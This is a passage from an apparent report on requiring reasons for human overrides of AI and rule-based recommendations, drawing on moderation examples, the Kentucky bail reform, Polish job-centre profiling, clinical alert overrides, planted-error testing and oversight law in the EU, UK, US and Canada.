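Suppose requiring a reason reduces right overrides from 110 to 105 per 1,000 posts and wrong ones from 40 to 25, which raises final accuracy from 87% to 88%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level, the organisation would need about 23,000 posts in each group and would have to check roughly 3,500 overrides in each. In practice it would need somewhat more, because decisions by the same reviewer tend to resemble each other. A large platform could manage this in a few weeks. A small fraud team could look only for bigger effects, but detecting a three-point change would take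 only about 2,600 cases per group, with fewer than 400 overrides to check in each.

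## Requiring a reason only from those who override

In the forecasting and antibiotic trials, only people who went against the system's advice had to give a reason. Most review screens work the same way. A moderator can accept a "threat" label with one click but has to fill in a form to override it. This gives her a small motive to accept the label, regardless of the post's content.

### The overrides that disappear

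If wrongly accepting a label and wrongly overriding one each carry a loss of 1, a reviewer following the override rule overrides when q, the probability that the label is right, is below (1 − k) / 2, where k is the personal burden of overriding. If the form raises k from 0 to 0.2, the cut-off falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and she no longer overrides labels with a q between 0.4 and 0.5.

With the form, the reviewer needs evidence 1.5 times as strong to override. For a label with a score of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, a likelihood ratio just below 1/4 used to justify an override, but now she needs one below 1/6.

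A k of 0.2 means that she minds the form a fifth as much as she minds a wrong decision. She may well mind 15 seconds of typing that much if her manager counts how many cases she finishes per hour and nobody ever tells her which decisions were wrong.

Reviewers who judge their evidence correctly lose little accuracy when only overrides require a reason. Of 100 labels with a 45% chance of being right, 55 are wrong, so accepting all 100 gives 10 fewer correct decisions than overriding them all. The effect can be much larger when reviewers misjudge their evidence. Suppose three teams each have 100 cases in which the reviewer believes the label has a 45% chance of being right. Having to fill in the form leads them to accept all of these labels, which they would otherwise override.

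| Team | Real chance that the label is right | Right overrides lost | Wrong overrides avoided | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges its evidence correctly | 45% | 55 | 45 | −10 |
| Overrates its own evidence | 65% | 35 | 65 | +30 |
| Defers too much to the AI | 25% | 75 | 25 | −50 |

The second team thinks an angry post is probably a joke whenever it contains an emoji, so most of the overrides it drops would have been errors. The third team has usually found decisive evidence in the thread, but doubts its overrides because it believes the AI must have had a good reason for its label. Most of the overrides the form leads it to drop would have been corrections.

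Experiments have found that some people rely too little on AI and others too much. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading, while many participants in the hiring experiment followed an AI that they knew lacked the most important fact.

To find out which kind of reviewers it has, an organisation could drop the form for a few weeks, ask reviewers how sure they are of each override, and check the overrides they were least sure of. If fewer than half of those overrides were right, removing them would help.

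### Adding blame to effort

Filling in a form takes the same effort whether the override is right or wrong. Blame comes only when somebody discovers a mistake, and it may depend on whether the reviewer had followed the system. Let e be the effort of overriding, Bo the blame for an override that proves wrong, and Ba the blame for accepting a label that proves wrong. A reviewer who considers all of these overrides when

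q < (Lw + Ba − e) / (Lw + Lo + Ba + Bo)

With losses of 1 and an e of 0.2, the cut-off is 0.4 if she expects no blame. It rises to 0.43 if she expects blame of 0.5 for either kind of mistake, because the typing then matters less to her relative to being right. It drops to 0.32 if she expects that blame only for wrong overrides.

Requiring a reason could make a reviewer who overrides a label either more or less open to blame. Her reasoning goes on file, where a supervisor can criticise it later, but an entry such as "thread shows flatmates joking" could also protect her if someone complains. A reviewer who accepted the label needs no such protection, because she can say she followed the system.

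Albright describes a 2022 theoretical model by McLaughlin and Spiess in which a recommendation can directly change a person's preferences as well as their beliefs. In the override rule, q represents the reviewer's beliefs, and the losses, effort and blame represent her preferences. A recommendation can therefore change her decision even when it gives her no new information and leaves q unchanged.

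### Bail judges in Kentucky

Albright tested this idea on bail decisions in Kentucky, using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. A court officer phoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and could mention a risk level of low, moderate or high. The level came from a points-based checklist, not machine learning. The judge took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to get out of jail.

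In June 2011 a new state law recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk. Risk levels were calculated as before, so judges who already knew a defendant's level learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation.

In Albright's model, a judge's reputation suffers if she releases someone without money bail and that person then misses court or gets arrested again. If she sets money bail and the defendant can't pay, he stays in jail, and no one can find out whether he would have behaved. The judge chooses the option with the lower expected loss. If the chance of misconduct is 15% and the damage to her reputation would be 5, release has an expected loss of 0.75. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 1, so its expected loss is 0.5, and she sets money bail.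 If the recommendation lets her share the blame and reduces the damage from 5 to 3, the expected loss from release falls to 0.45, and she releases him even though her opinion of him hasn't changed.

After the law took effect, lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, while those for high-risk defendants showed no similar jump. If judges had used recommendations only as information, the law should not have changed their decisions. Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the high-risk boundary and found an increase of 6.2 points, from a base of 16%.

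The law also began requiring judges to consider the risk level, which could explain part of this. Albright estimates that they had used it in only about 80% of cases before. After adjusting for that, she estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%. She also looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, because their risk level would hardly surprise a judge. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 points for them too.

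*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) quotes Albright's explanation that the legislature may now take some of the blame for a lenient choice. Albright's study doesn't measure blame directly, and its results also fit a simpler explanation, that judges did what the legislature had told them it wanted.

Judges could set money bail against the recommendation if they gave a reason, and a few words to the officer on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. The study separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the risk prediction, but not from that of the requirement to give a reason, which began at the same time as the recommendation and applied to the same cases. Giving a reason took almost no effort, so if the requirement mattered at all, it was probably because judges had to say openly that they were departing from the law's recommendation.

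Kentucky also differs from moderation in whether accepting or overriding risks a visible mistake. As McKay points out, only a judge's lenient decisions can visibly go wrong. Kentucky's recommendation favoured leniency, so fear of a visible mistake gave judges a reason to override it. The same fear gives a moderator a reason to accept a "threat" label. If she wrongly accepts it, a harmless post disappears and few people notice, but if she wrongly overrides it, a real threat stays up and the decision is in her name. Asking only overriders for a reason adds to this existing pressure to accept.

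Albright gives an example of that pressure from Milwaukee, where a district attorney faced calls for his removal after a defendant given low bail later committed a lethal crime. Part of the criticism was that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

### How the Kentucky effect faded

The reform lost much of its effect within a few years. The Intercept, a news site, cites a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson, which found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson's explanation was that judges were returning to their old habits. No one oversaw how they used the scores, and they faced no penalty for ignoring them.

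A reason that nobody checks may lose its effect in the same way. The first time a judge says "flight risk" to justify an override, she may consider whether it is true. After a few hundred calls, she probably says it automatically to set money bail. This is a guess, because the published figures don't include the reasons judges gave. If it is right, a trial lasting a few weeks could overstate the lasting effect of a required reason, whether good or bad.

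Judges were also more likely to override a moderate risk score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black, according to a 2019 study, again as reported by The Intercept. Stevenson said that judges treated the same label as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black ones. Having to give a brief reason evidently doesn't stop people from applying different standards, since "flight risk" can justify an override for anyone. One man with a moderate score had bail set at $15,000 after the authorities decided he might flee because he came from a city an hour's drive away. He couldn't pay, spent six months in jail and then pleaded guilty.

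### Immigration recommendations in Britain

The Home Office tool IPIC shows how a screen can favour acceptance in more than one way. The Home Office told the ICO that the tool's rules include or exclude certain conditions to recommend which immigration action an official could consider next. The tool was meant to save staff time looking for the next suitable case.

Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* draws on training materials that the group obtained after a year of information requests. According to these materials, the tool makes recommendations on deportations, immigration bail conditions and the settlement scheme for EU citizens. Officials have to explain their decision only when they reject a recommendation. They also have longer to change a rejected recommendation than an accepted one.

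The longer window for rejections gives officials more time to reverse a rejection than an acceptance. If they make the same mistakes as people in most experiments on AI advice, they wrongly accept recommendations more often than they wrongly reject them, so they have less time to correct the more common error.

Privacy International fears that officials with targets and a backlog will approve recommendations without properly checking them. This is plausible, but the group's analysis gives no figures on how often officials reject recommendations or how often the tool is wrong. The group took the matter to the data regulator in its *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), and attached the redacted manuals.

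Some evidence from the United States suggests that recommendations strongly affect immigration decisions. Albright cites a 2024 study by Hausman, which found that the immigration agency ICE released half as many people after its software stopped recommending release. ICE changed the software's risk predictions at the same time, so the missing recommendation may explain only part of the drop.

### Job-centre profiles in Poland

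Figures from Poland show how often staff disagreed with a system that required them to justify doing so. From 2014, job centres used a scoring tool to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. Like IPIC, the tool followed fixed rules. About a third were put in the third group, for which there was hardly any help. They had no right to appeal, so the counsellor was the main safeguard against a wrong result.

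A counsellor could change the group, but had to type a justification. The software also displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded all such changes, and the ministry could inspect them. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that, in early ministry figures, counsellors changed the group in only 0.58% of cases. Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had done so at least once.

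The researchers attribute this reluctance partly to the written justification, because it took time and the ministry might check it. In 2014 each counsellor had 234 unemployed people on average, and in December of that year the average interview took 5.2 minutes. A justification that took one minute to write would have made the interview almost 20% longer. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* also lists lack of time as a reason, along with fear of repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. In the formula above, lack of time corresponds to e and fear of repercussions to Bo.

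The low override rate is a problem because the staff didn't seem to think the groups were nearly always right. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres said the profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted changes to the system. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that counsellors were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it. Some worked around it without openly correcting the result.

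Counsellors had plenty of opportunity to influence the score during the interview. They entered 16 of the 24 answers the tool used to calculate it, and didn't have to justify ticking one box instead of another. Some of the boxes fitted badly. The list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, for example, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" when a person's only problem was having no address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third group whatever the score. The 0.58% therefore leaves out disagreements that counsellors settled through the answers they entered.

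A moderation platform could create the same problem if it lets reviewers correct a post's language or translation and then rescores the post. A reviewer who dislikes the label might adjust the input until the label changes, and the log would show an acceptance.

The Polish figures can't show how much the justification contributed, because every counsellor faced the same requirement, warning and workload, and there is no group without the form to compare them with. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same tool, identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological factors that shaped how staff supervised it. The form is only one of them. The government decided to abolish the tool by December 2019, after the constitutional court had objected to it on the separate ground that the law passed by parliament did not specify which data the tool could use.

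### When it makes sense to ask only overriders

There are good arguments for requiring a reason only for overrides, and the first is that it saves time. In the invented example from the first section, moderators accepted 850 of 1,000 labels and overrode 150. If each reason takes 15 seconds to give, explaining only the overrides takes 38 minutes, while explaining every decision takes more than four hours. The organisation also has to pay someone to read the reasons. Most reasons for the 850 acceptances would be some version of "it's a threat", which the reader already knows from the label. An override is more likely to involve private evidence, and the reason may be the only record of it.

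The harm from a small obstacle to overriding depends on how often the label is right in the cases that reviewers want to override, as the previous section showed. The invented classifier is right 80% of the time, but in only 40 of the 150 cases where reviewers disagreed with it. Its overall accuracy therefore doesn't support the second argument for the requirement, that the obstacle does little harm because the model is usually right.

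The form also can't prevent wrong acceptances, the more common mistake in that example, because reviewers have to give a reason only when they override. They made 90 wrong acceptances and 40 wrong overrides. Even if the form prevented every wrong override and no right ones, all 90 wrong acceptances would remain.

### Asking about both choices, a sample or the doubtful cases

If accepting and overriding both require a reason, the effort appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. What matters is the difference between the two. With losses of 1, the cut-off is

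q < (1 − (effort of overriding − effort of accepting)) / 2

If accepting and overriding each take 0.2, the cut-off goes back to 0.5. Requiring a single click to accept and a written sentence to override wouldn't achieve this, because most of the difference in effort would remain. Reviewers might also learn to enter "agree with AI" every time they accept. It may be better to ask a question they can answer only by looking, such as what the message before the post was about.

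Another option is to ask for reasons for a random sample of all decisions, both acceptances and overrides. Accepting doesn't make a reviewer less likely to be asked, so the cut-off stays at 0.5, and a 10% sample takes only 25 minutes per 1,000 posts. But the organisation would get reasons for just 15 of the 150 overrides. To get more, it could ask about half of the overrides and 9% of the acceptances, which would give about 75 reasons of each kind. Reviewers would then be more likely to be asked when they override, which brings back some of the bias. With an effort of 0.2, the cut-off would be about 0.46.

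The organisation also has to choose when to tell reviewers that a post is in the sample. If they learn this before deciding, they may look more carefully at that post and less carefully at the others. If they learn it afterwards, having to give a reason can't improve that decision, though knowing they might be asked for one might make them more careful in general.

The third option is to ask for reasons only when the AI's confidence is low. If that covers the 15% of posts with the lowest confidence scores, reviewers write 150 reasons per 1,000 posts, as many as under the one-sided form. Those posts are the most likely to be mislabeled, provided the scores rank them well. The drawback is that nobody has to explain accepting a wrong label when the AI's confidence is high.

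| Who must give a reason | Reasons per 1,000 posts | Reasons for wrong acceptances | Cut-off if a reason takes 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who overrides | 150 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 90 | 0.50 |
| A random 10% of decisions | 100 | about 9 | 0.50 |
| Everyone, on the 15% of posts with the lowest scores | 150 | probably more than 13 | 0.50 on all posts |

The counts are based on the assumption that reviewers decide as they did before. A random sample of 150 posts would include about 13 wrong acceptances, and the same number of low-scoring posts should include more.

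The low-confidence rule covers both accepting and overriding a label, because applying it only to overrides would discourage reviewers from correcting the labels that most need it. An organisation that insists on requiring reasons only for overrides would do better to require them when reviewers override high-confidence labels, provided the scores are calibrated. Loconte and colleagues found that people rejected confident accusations even from an accurate AI, which gives some support for making those overrides harder.

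The forecasting, warfarin and antibiotic trials tested requiring a reason only for overrides, against no requirement or a different alert. The automation-bias experiments came closer to requiring pilots to explain both overrides and acceptances, but didn't require a reason for each decision. An organisation that already plans to compare a required reason with none could add a third group of reviewers who must explain acceptances too.

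## What override records are used for, and what the law requires

Requiring reviewers to give a reason leaves a record of why they disagreed with the AI, even if it doesn't improve their decisions. Engineers can use these records to find faults in the system, and managers can use them to check the reviewers. Some laws also require organisations to keep records, or to give reviewers certain information and powers.

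### Grouping reasons to find a fault

A single override reason rarely shows engineers what to fix. If a reviewer reports that the classifier scored a bad translation, the translation software may be broken, or it may have mistranslated one unusual post. To find out, engineers group the reasons by rule or model version, by type of input and by time, and look for a group in which one reason has become more common.

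Suppose a platform's reviewers check 5,000 posts a week, and 1,000 of those posts go through translation software before the classifier scores them. On a Monday, the platform installs a new version of the translation software. These are the overrides that reviewers coded "Input missing or wrong":

| Posts | Week before | Week after |
|---|---|---|
| In the original language | 8 of 4,000 (0.2%) | 9 of 4,000 (0.2%) |
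| Translated | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 70 of 1,000 (7%) |

The increase affects only translated posts and starts with the update, so the new software is the likely cause. Engineers can test this by running the 70 posts through the old version and scoring them again. They would probably have missed the problem from the overall override rate alone. If reviewers overrode 750 labels in the first week, the extra 65 would have raised the rate only from 15% to 16.3%.

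This works only if the log holds enough detail. In Lonkar's framework for financial documents, the log records the reviewer's action, the time, a reason code and any later correction. A classifier's log also needs the type of input, the model version and the settings. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 topics, using eight reasonable setups. Accuracy was between 68.2% and 70.3% across all eight, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the setup. When Yorke ran one setup five times unchanged, 5.4% of the questions still changed label at least once. An engineer who doesn't know which setup produced a disputed label may be unable to reproduce it.

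Grouping overrides can also show where a problem is without showing its cause. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, sorted overridden alerts at the Mayo Clinic by site, department, staff role and time. Of about 1,500 alerts that interrupted staff, 11 accounted for nearly half of all overrides in the first half of 2023. Overrides had risen sharply for three of the 11, including one that warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Overrides of this alert jumped in April, mostly at one site.

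Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to the software. In interviews, clinical staff identified several causes, including that the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks around that time. Nobody could have identified the mask change from the override counts the team had started with.

### Irritated comments

Free text can sometimes supply the cause. A student reading override comments at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, noticed that some sounded angry. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2018) then studied 36,369 comments that clinicians typed when overriding fixed-rule alerts between May 2015 and March 2017.

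The researchers took the 120 rules with at least ten comments, read up to 50 comments per rule, and compared them with the patients' records and the rule's logic. They found 62 of the rules were broken, meaning the alert had appeared at least once when the rule's stated logic didn't call for it. Another 13 could be improved because they ignored something important in the record. Together, these 75 rules were 27% of the rules that had produced an alert in that period.

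Some comments led almost directly to the fault. One alert was meant to appear for patients on digoxin, a heart drug, who had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Doctors commented that the test was there and the result was normal. The alert was also appearing whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed", which describes a damaged blood sample, instead of a number. After the hospital group corrected the rule, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

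Another alert recommended a beta blocker for heart patients who were already taking one. One clinician typed, "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" The drug database listed carvedilol as an "alpha/beta blocker", and whoever wrote the rule had left that class out.

To avoid reading all 36,000 comments, Aaron and colleagues tested three ways of deciding which rules to examine first. A random choice of 20 rules would have included 12 or 13 faulty ones.

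| How the researchers ranked the rules | Faulty rules among the top 20 |
|---|---|
| Share of alerts that drew a comment | 8 |
| Share of comments with irritated words or punctuation | 16 |
| Share of comments that a trained text classifier flagged | 17 |

The tone of the comments was therefore a guide to which rules were faulty, but the amount of comment was not. The text classifier took much more work than the word list and found only one more faulty rule. The hospital group dropped the classifier because the comments are so short, 25 characters on average, that staff can read all the new ones every day. The people who maintain the alerts now get the new comments in a daily email that uses the word list to highlight the irritated ones. The researchers built and tested the word list on the same comments, so it might do less well elsewhere. It would also find little in comments like those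 Alsaidan and colleagues collected, most of which were nonsense.

After finding the cause of an AI classifier's errors, engineers would still have to work out how to fix them. A programmer can add "alpha/beta blocker" to a rule, but a trained model has no such line to correct. If moderators keep typing "song lyric", engineers can add lyrics to the training data or let the model see more of the thread. They then have to test the model on new posts to check that it has improved and hasn't started missing real threats that sound like lyrics.

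Override comments also can't reveal an alert that should have appeared but didn't. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found this kind of failure particularly difficult to detect. The threat classifier fails in the same way when it labels a threat harmless, because that threat never enters the reviewers' queue.

### When the code is "Inaccurate warning"

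A fixed code is easier to search than free text, but it would help find faults only if people used it to report real ones. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) tested whether staff did so in six intensive-care units at a US teaching hospital. They could override a medication alert without explanation or choose one of six reasons, including "Inaccurate warning". These alerts also followed fixed rules.

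Staff chose that reason for only 268 of 26,501 overrides, or 1%. Of the 493 people who overrode an alert, 22 ever used it. The researchers checked 93 of these overrides against the patients' records, covering the three types of alert they considered most important:

| Type of alert | Overrides checked | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 48 | 40 (83%) |
| Dose | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| Drug interaction | 15 | 0 |

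Many of the allergy overrides pointed to problems the hospital could fix. In 30 cases, the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. In others, the software had matched the wrong ingredient, for example by treating an allergy to heparin as an allergy to the salt water it came in. But staff corrected the allergy list in only one case, so the same alerts could come back.

The result for drug interactions looks worse than it probably was. The researchers counted an override as inappropriate if the two drugs put the patient at any risk, however rare the harm, so hardly any interaction warning could have been inaccurate by their standard. Most of these warnings were about heart rhythm, and the researchers suggest that staff may have felt safe overriding them because intensive-care patients are closely monitored. If so, staff used "inaccurate" to mean something like "not a problem here",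 a confusion that separate codes are supposed to prevent.

It can be worth reading every entry under a code that people seldom choose, since one person can read 268 entries in a few days at most. But a rule with no entries under that code may still be faulty, because more than 95% of the staff never used the code.

### Why overrides make poor training labels

Engineers could retrain the classifier on reviewed labels, but these would include the reviewers' mistakes. In the invented example from the first section, 130 of the 1,000 labels are wrong after review, because the moderators accepted 90 of the classifier's errors and overturned 40 correct labels. Training only on the overrides would be worse, because 40 of the 150, or 27%, are mistakes.

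Random mistakes would do limited damage, but reviewers tend to keep missing the same kinds of error. Suppose 120 of the classifier's 200 errors are jokes and 80 are harmless posts in a dialect the reviewers don't know. They correct 100 of the jokes but only 10 of the dialect posts, which gives the 110 correct overrides in the example. A model trained on these labels will get better at recognizing jokes, but it will also learn to classify harmless posts in the dialect as threats, because 70 of the 80 carry that label. If the engineers also test the new model on reviewed labels, those mistakes will count as successes.

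Retraining a model on overrides that rest on private evidence can introduce new errors. The reviewer cleared the post about the leftovers because of the thread. If the model is retrained on the post alone, it learns that "I will kill you" is harmless and may miss a real threat with the same wording. Engineers should either give the model the thread or leave such posts out of the training data. Reason codes can help them find these posts if the list of codes distinguishes evidence in the post from evidence elsewhere.

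A bank never learns whether the applicants it declines would have defaulted. Suppose 100 applicants have low scores. Underwriters approve 20 of them because of something the score left out, such as a new job, and 2 of the 20 default. Of the 80 they decline, 32 would have defaulted. The true default rate for the group is 34%, but the bank's records show 10%. A model trained on those records will treat applicants with low scores as fairly safe, including those with no new job.

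The usual remedy is to collect some labels that don't depend on what the reviewers decided. The platform could have a second person recheck all 150 overrides and a random 170 of the 850 acceptances, without seeing the AI's label or the first reviewer's. Each rechecked acceptance represents five, so if 18 of the 170 are wrong, the platform can estimate that reviewers missed about 90 errors. A bank can't recheck a loan it never made, so FICO suggested that banks approve a small share of the applicants they would otherwise decline.

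Running the same model again is no substitute for a second person. For each of 191 questions in Yorke's experiment, all eight setups produced the same label, and it differed from the one the human coders had chosen. The coders may have been wrong about some of these, but agreement among eight setups of one model is weak evidence that they were.

### Planting wrong labels

An organisation can directly measure how often its reviewers catch errors by taking posts whose correct label it knows, showing them with a wrong label, and mixing them into the normal queue.

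If a reviewer replaces 22 of 50 planted labels, she has caught 44%, but with so few posts the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 58%. In a queue with 200 wrong labels, she might leave anywhere from 84 to 138 in place. A colleague who catches 28 of 50 hasn't shown that she is better, since a gap of that size could easily be luck. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 380 planted posts, so the method suits teams better than individuals.

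The test also has to include correct labels. A reviewer who overrides everything would catch all 50 planted errors, and only her overrides of correct labels would show that she isn't reading the posts.

Planted errors should resemble the classifier's real ones, because anyone would notice a recipe labelled as a threat. The classifier's past mistakes are better material than invented ones, especially mistakes found in random rechecks. Mistakes that reviewers caught are too easy, since someone has already spotted them. The software must also restore the right label after each test so that the platform doesn't take down harmless posts. It seems fair to tell reviewers that they will be tested, but not which posts are tests.

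In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that scores teaching videos, moving some scores by at least two points. Twelve experts first scored 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers told them that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it.

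The analysis covered 26 planted errors. Experts said they disagreed with these errors 44% of the time and with the AI's correct scores 10% of the time. They noticed 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors, so a team's catch rate depends heavily on how large the planted errors are.

These figures would be poor for moderators. If a team caught 44% of the wrong labels in the 1,000-post example and overrode 10% of the right ones, it would make 88 right overrides and 80 wrong ones, raising accuracy only from 80% to 80.8%. With a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the same rates would lower accuracy to 85.4%. To interpret a catch rate, a manager also needs to know how often reviewers overturn correct labels.

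The experts in the study did less harm than this because they had already given their own scores, and disagreeing with the AI left those scores unchanged. They revised only 21% of their scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised a bad score without changing their own. That may have been the right response, since an expert who thinks the AI is wrong has no reason to adopt its score. On an accept-or-override screen, by contrast, a reviewer who misses an error lets the wrong label stand.

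The correct scores are also uncertain, because one researcher set them after reading the AI's comments, and the experts agreed with each other only moderately. In a video on cell division, the AI pointed out a real mistake about when DNA is copied that all 12 experts had missed. Anyone who plants errors for moderators should first have two people confirm the correct label.

### What managers can learn from an override rate

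Reviewers who override 15% of labels can be excellent or terrible, as the first section showed, and the override rate is even harder to interpret when reviewers have different queues. Managers may still be tempted to use it instead of planted errors, because it is already in the log and planting errors takes work.

| | Labels reviewed | Wrong labels | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Override rate |
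|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| Reviewer B | 1,000 | 300 | 80 | 20 | 10% |

In this invented comparison, A misses no errors and B misses 220, yet B looks like the more critical reviewer. A manager who saw only the override rates might tell A to be less trusting. If he set a minimum rate of 5%, A could meet it only by overturning correct labels.

A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless or that the system is wrong. At the Mayo Clinic, staff overrode 99% of the alerts about medication lists that nobody had verified. An expert panel there blamed the timing, because doctors often opened the list before pharmacists had finished their part. For four of the eight alerts with steadily high override rates, the panel's explanation was that the hospital needed the alert to meet a regulatory requirement.

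The override rate can also change when reviewers' judgment stays the same. Yorke applied one rule to the eight GPT-4o setups: send every label with a score below 0.99 to a person. People would have received between 0.9% and 41.0% of the labels, depending on the setup. Some of that range may come from how the scores were extracted, because in setups where the model reasoned first, the score could come from a point before its final answer. A team that suddenly gets 40 times as many labels, most of them easier, will override a smaller share.

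A sudden change in the override rate is still a good reason for the manager to check the queue, the model and the reviewers. The manager can then use rechecks or planted errors to find out which of them changed.

### How US bank supervisors treat overrides

Bank supervisors in the United States used to treat a high override rate, or overrides that regularly improved on the model, as a sign that the model might need revising. In their 2011 guidance on model risk (the risk of loss from models that are wrong or misused), they asked banks to examine why staff overrode a model and to track how the overrides turned out.

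That reasoning holds if the bank can give the model whatever the staff know. It is weaker if they learned it from something like a phone call, because their overrides could then keep improving on even the best model that the available inputs allow.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other supervisors, replaces the 2011 guidance and has no passage on overrides. Its nearest equivalents are general recommendations that banks compare a model's output with actual outcomes, listen to users' feedback, and keep documents that help them track exceptions.

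The new guidance also carries less weight. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of the law. They expect it to matter mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover simple rule-based software or generative AI, such as a language model that labels cases. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the supervisor of national banks, also withdraws the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and announces a request for information on how banks use AI.

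In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of what it calls "super intelligence". According to Newsroom America, the framework sets no new expectations for banks.

FICO's undated advice says regulators will require banks to document and monitor every override. The current federal guidance on model risk does not go that far. A bank still has a good reason to do so, because it may have to tell a rejected applicant the loan officer's own reasons.

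### The EU AI Act

Most of the EU AI Act's duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, and AI in many medical devices. The Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Its list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary content moderation, so the threat classifier would probably fall outside these duties. The duties start in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

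Three articles matter most for a review screen. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically while it runs. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output in any particular case. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

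The provider must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, as Yorke notes in a comparison of 37 UK and EU policy documents. This helps an organisation more than it helps a reviewer judging a single case, because an average accuracy of 90% doesn't show whether a particular label is right.

None of these articles requires a reviewer to record why she overrode the system. The Act comes closest to controlling individual reviews in its rules for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify both reviewers.

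The Act is also vague about how well people have to review, and no article sets a minimum share of the AI's errors that they must catch. Yorke found that the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but lets providers choose them. A provider could meet the duty to make overriding possible with a button that reviewers hardly ever use.

### The United Kingdom and California

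Under UK data-protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no meaningful human involvement in it. If such a decision is significant for someone, the organisation must let that person contest it and have a human review it.

The ICO has long said in its guidance on AI that a reviewer's role is meaningful only if she has the authority and competence to go against the recommendation and weighs it along with other information about the case. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have really assessed its output, the ICO may regard their decisions as solely automated.

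A low override rate can therefore attract attention, but it doesn't show whether reviewers are reading the cases, since they should nearly always agree with a very accurate system. An organisation with a low rate needs other evidence that its staff read the cases, and results from tests with planted errors would be much more convincing than the reasons given for the few overrides.

Public bodies also have guidance that isn't legally binding. Yorke describes a government testing framework that recommends trying out the override mechanism itself and checking whether people without technical training can spot output that is invented, biased or off topic.

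California's rules on automated decision-making technology work in a similar way. They cover businesses that make significant decisions about people, in areas such as lending, housing, jobs and healthcare. Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A decision falls outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the system's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

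A business that doesn't meet the three conditions has to notify people, explain how it used the technology, and in many cases let them opt out. A bank could avoid these duties by giving its underwriters real power and enough information to use it. The conditions don't include a log or a written reason, but a business with neither would find it hard to prove it met them.

### US clinicians and Canadian officials

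The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law passed in 2016, gives software companies an incentive to show clinicians the basis for a recommendation. It exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can independently review that basis and so don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images, such as a chest X-ray classifier, can't use this exemption. The exemption doesn't depend on any record of what the clinician decided.

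A 2024 federal rule required certified patient-record systems to let users see information about a predictive model, such as how its developers had trained and tested it. For rule-based decision support, the rule also required a way for users to give feedback, and an exportable record of the action taken, the user, the date and the place. Users did not have to give feedback. In December 2025 the health department proposed dropping the requirement for information about models, so hospitals should check which version is in force.

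Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments, even when a system only recommends a decision to an official. Departments rate each system from level I to level IV by likely impact. A human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, but the system may decide alone at the lower levels. Departments must also document decisions and explain them to the people affected. The rating questionnaire asks whether people can override the system and whether there is a process for logging overrides. The answers affect the system's score, but the questionnaire does not itself require departments to allow overrides or log them.

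| | Information for the reviewer | Power to override | Log | Reason for overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Required | Required | Required | Not required |
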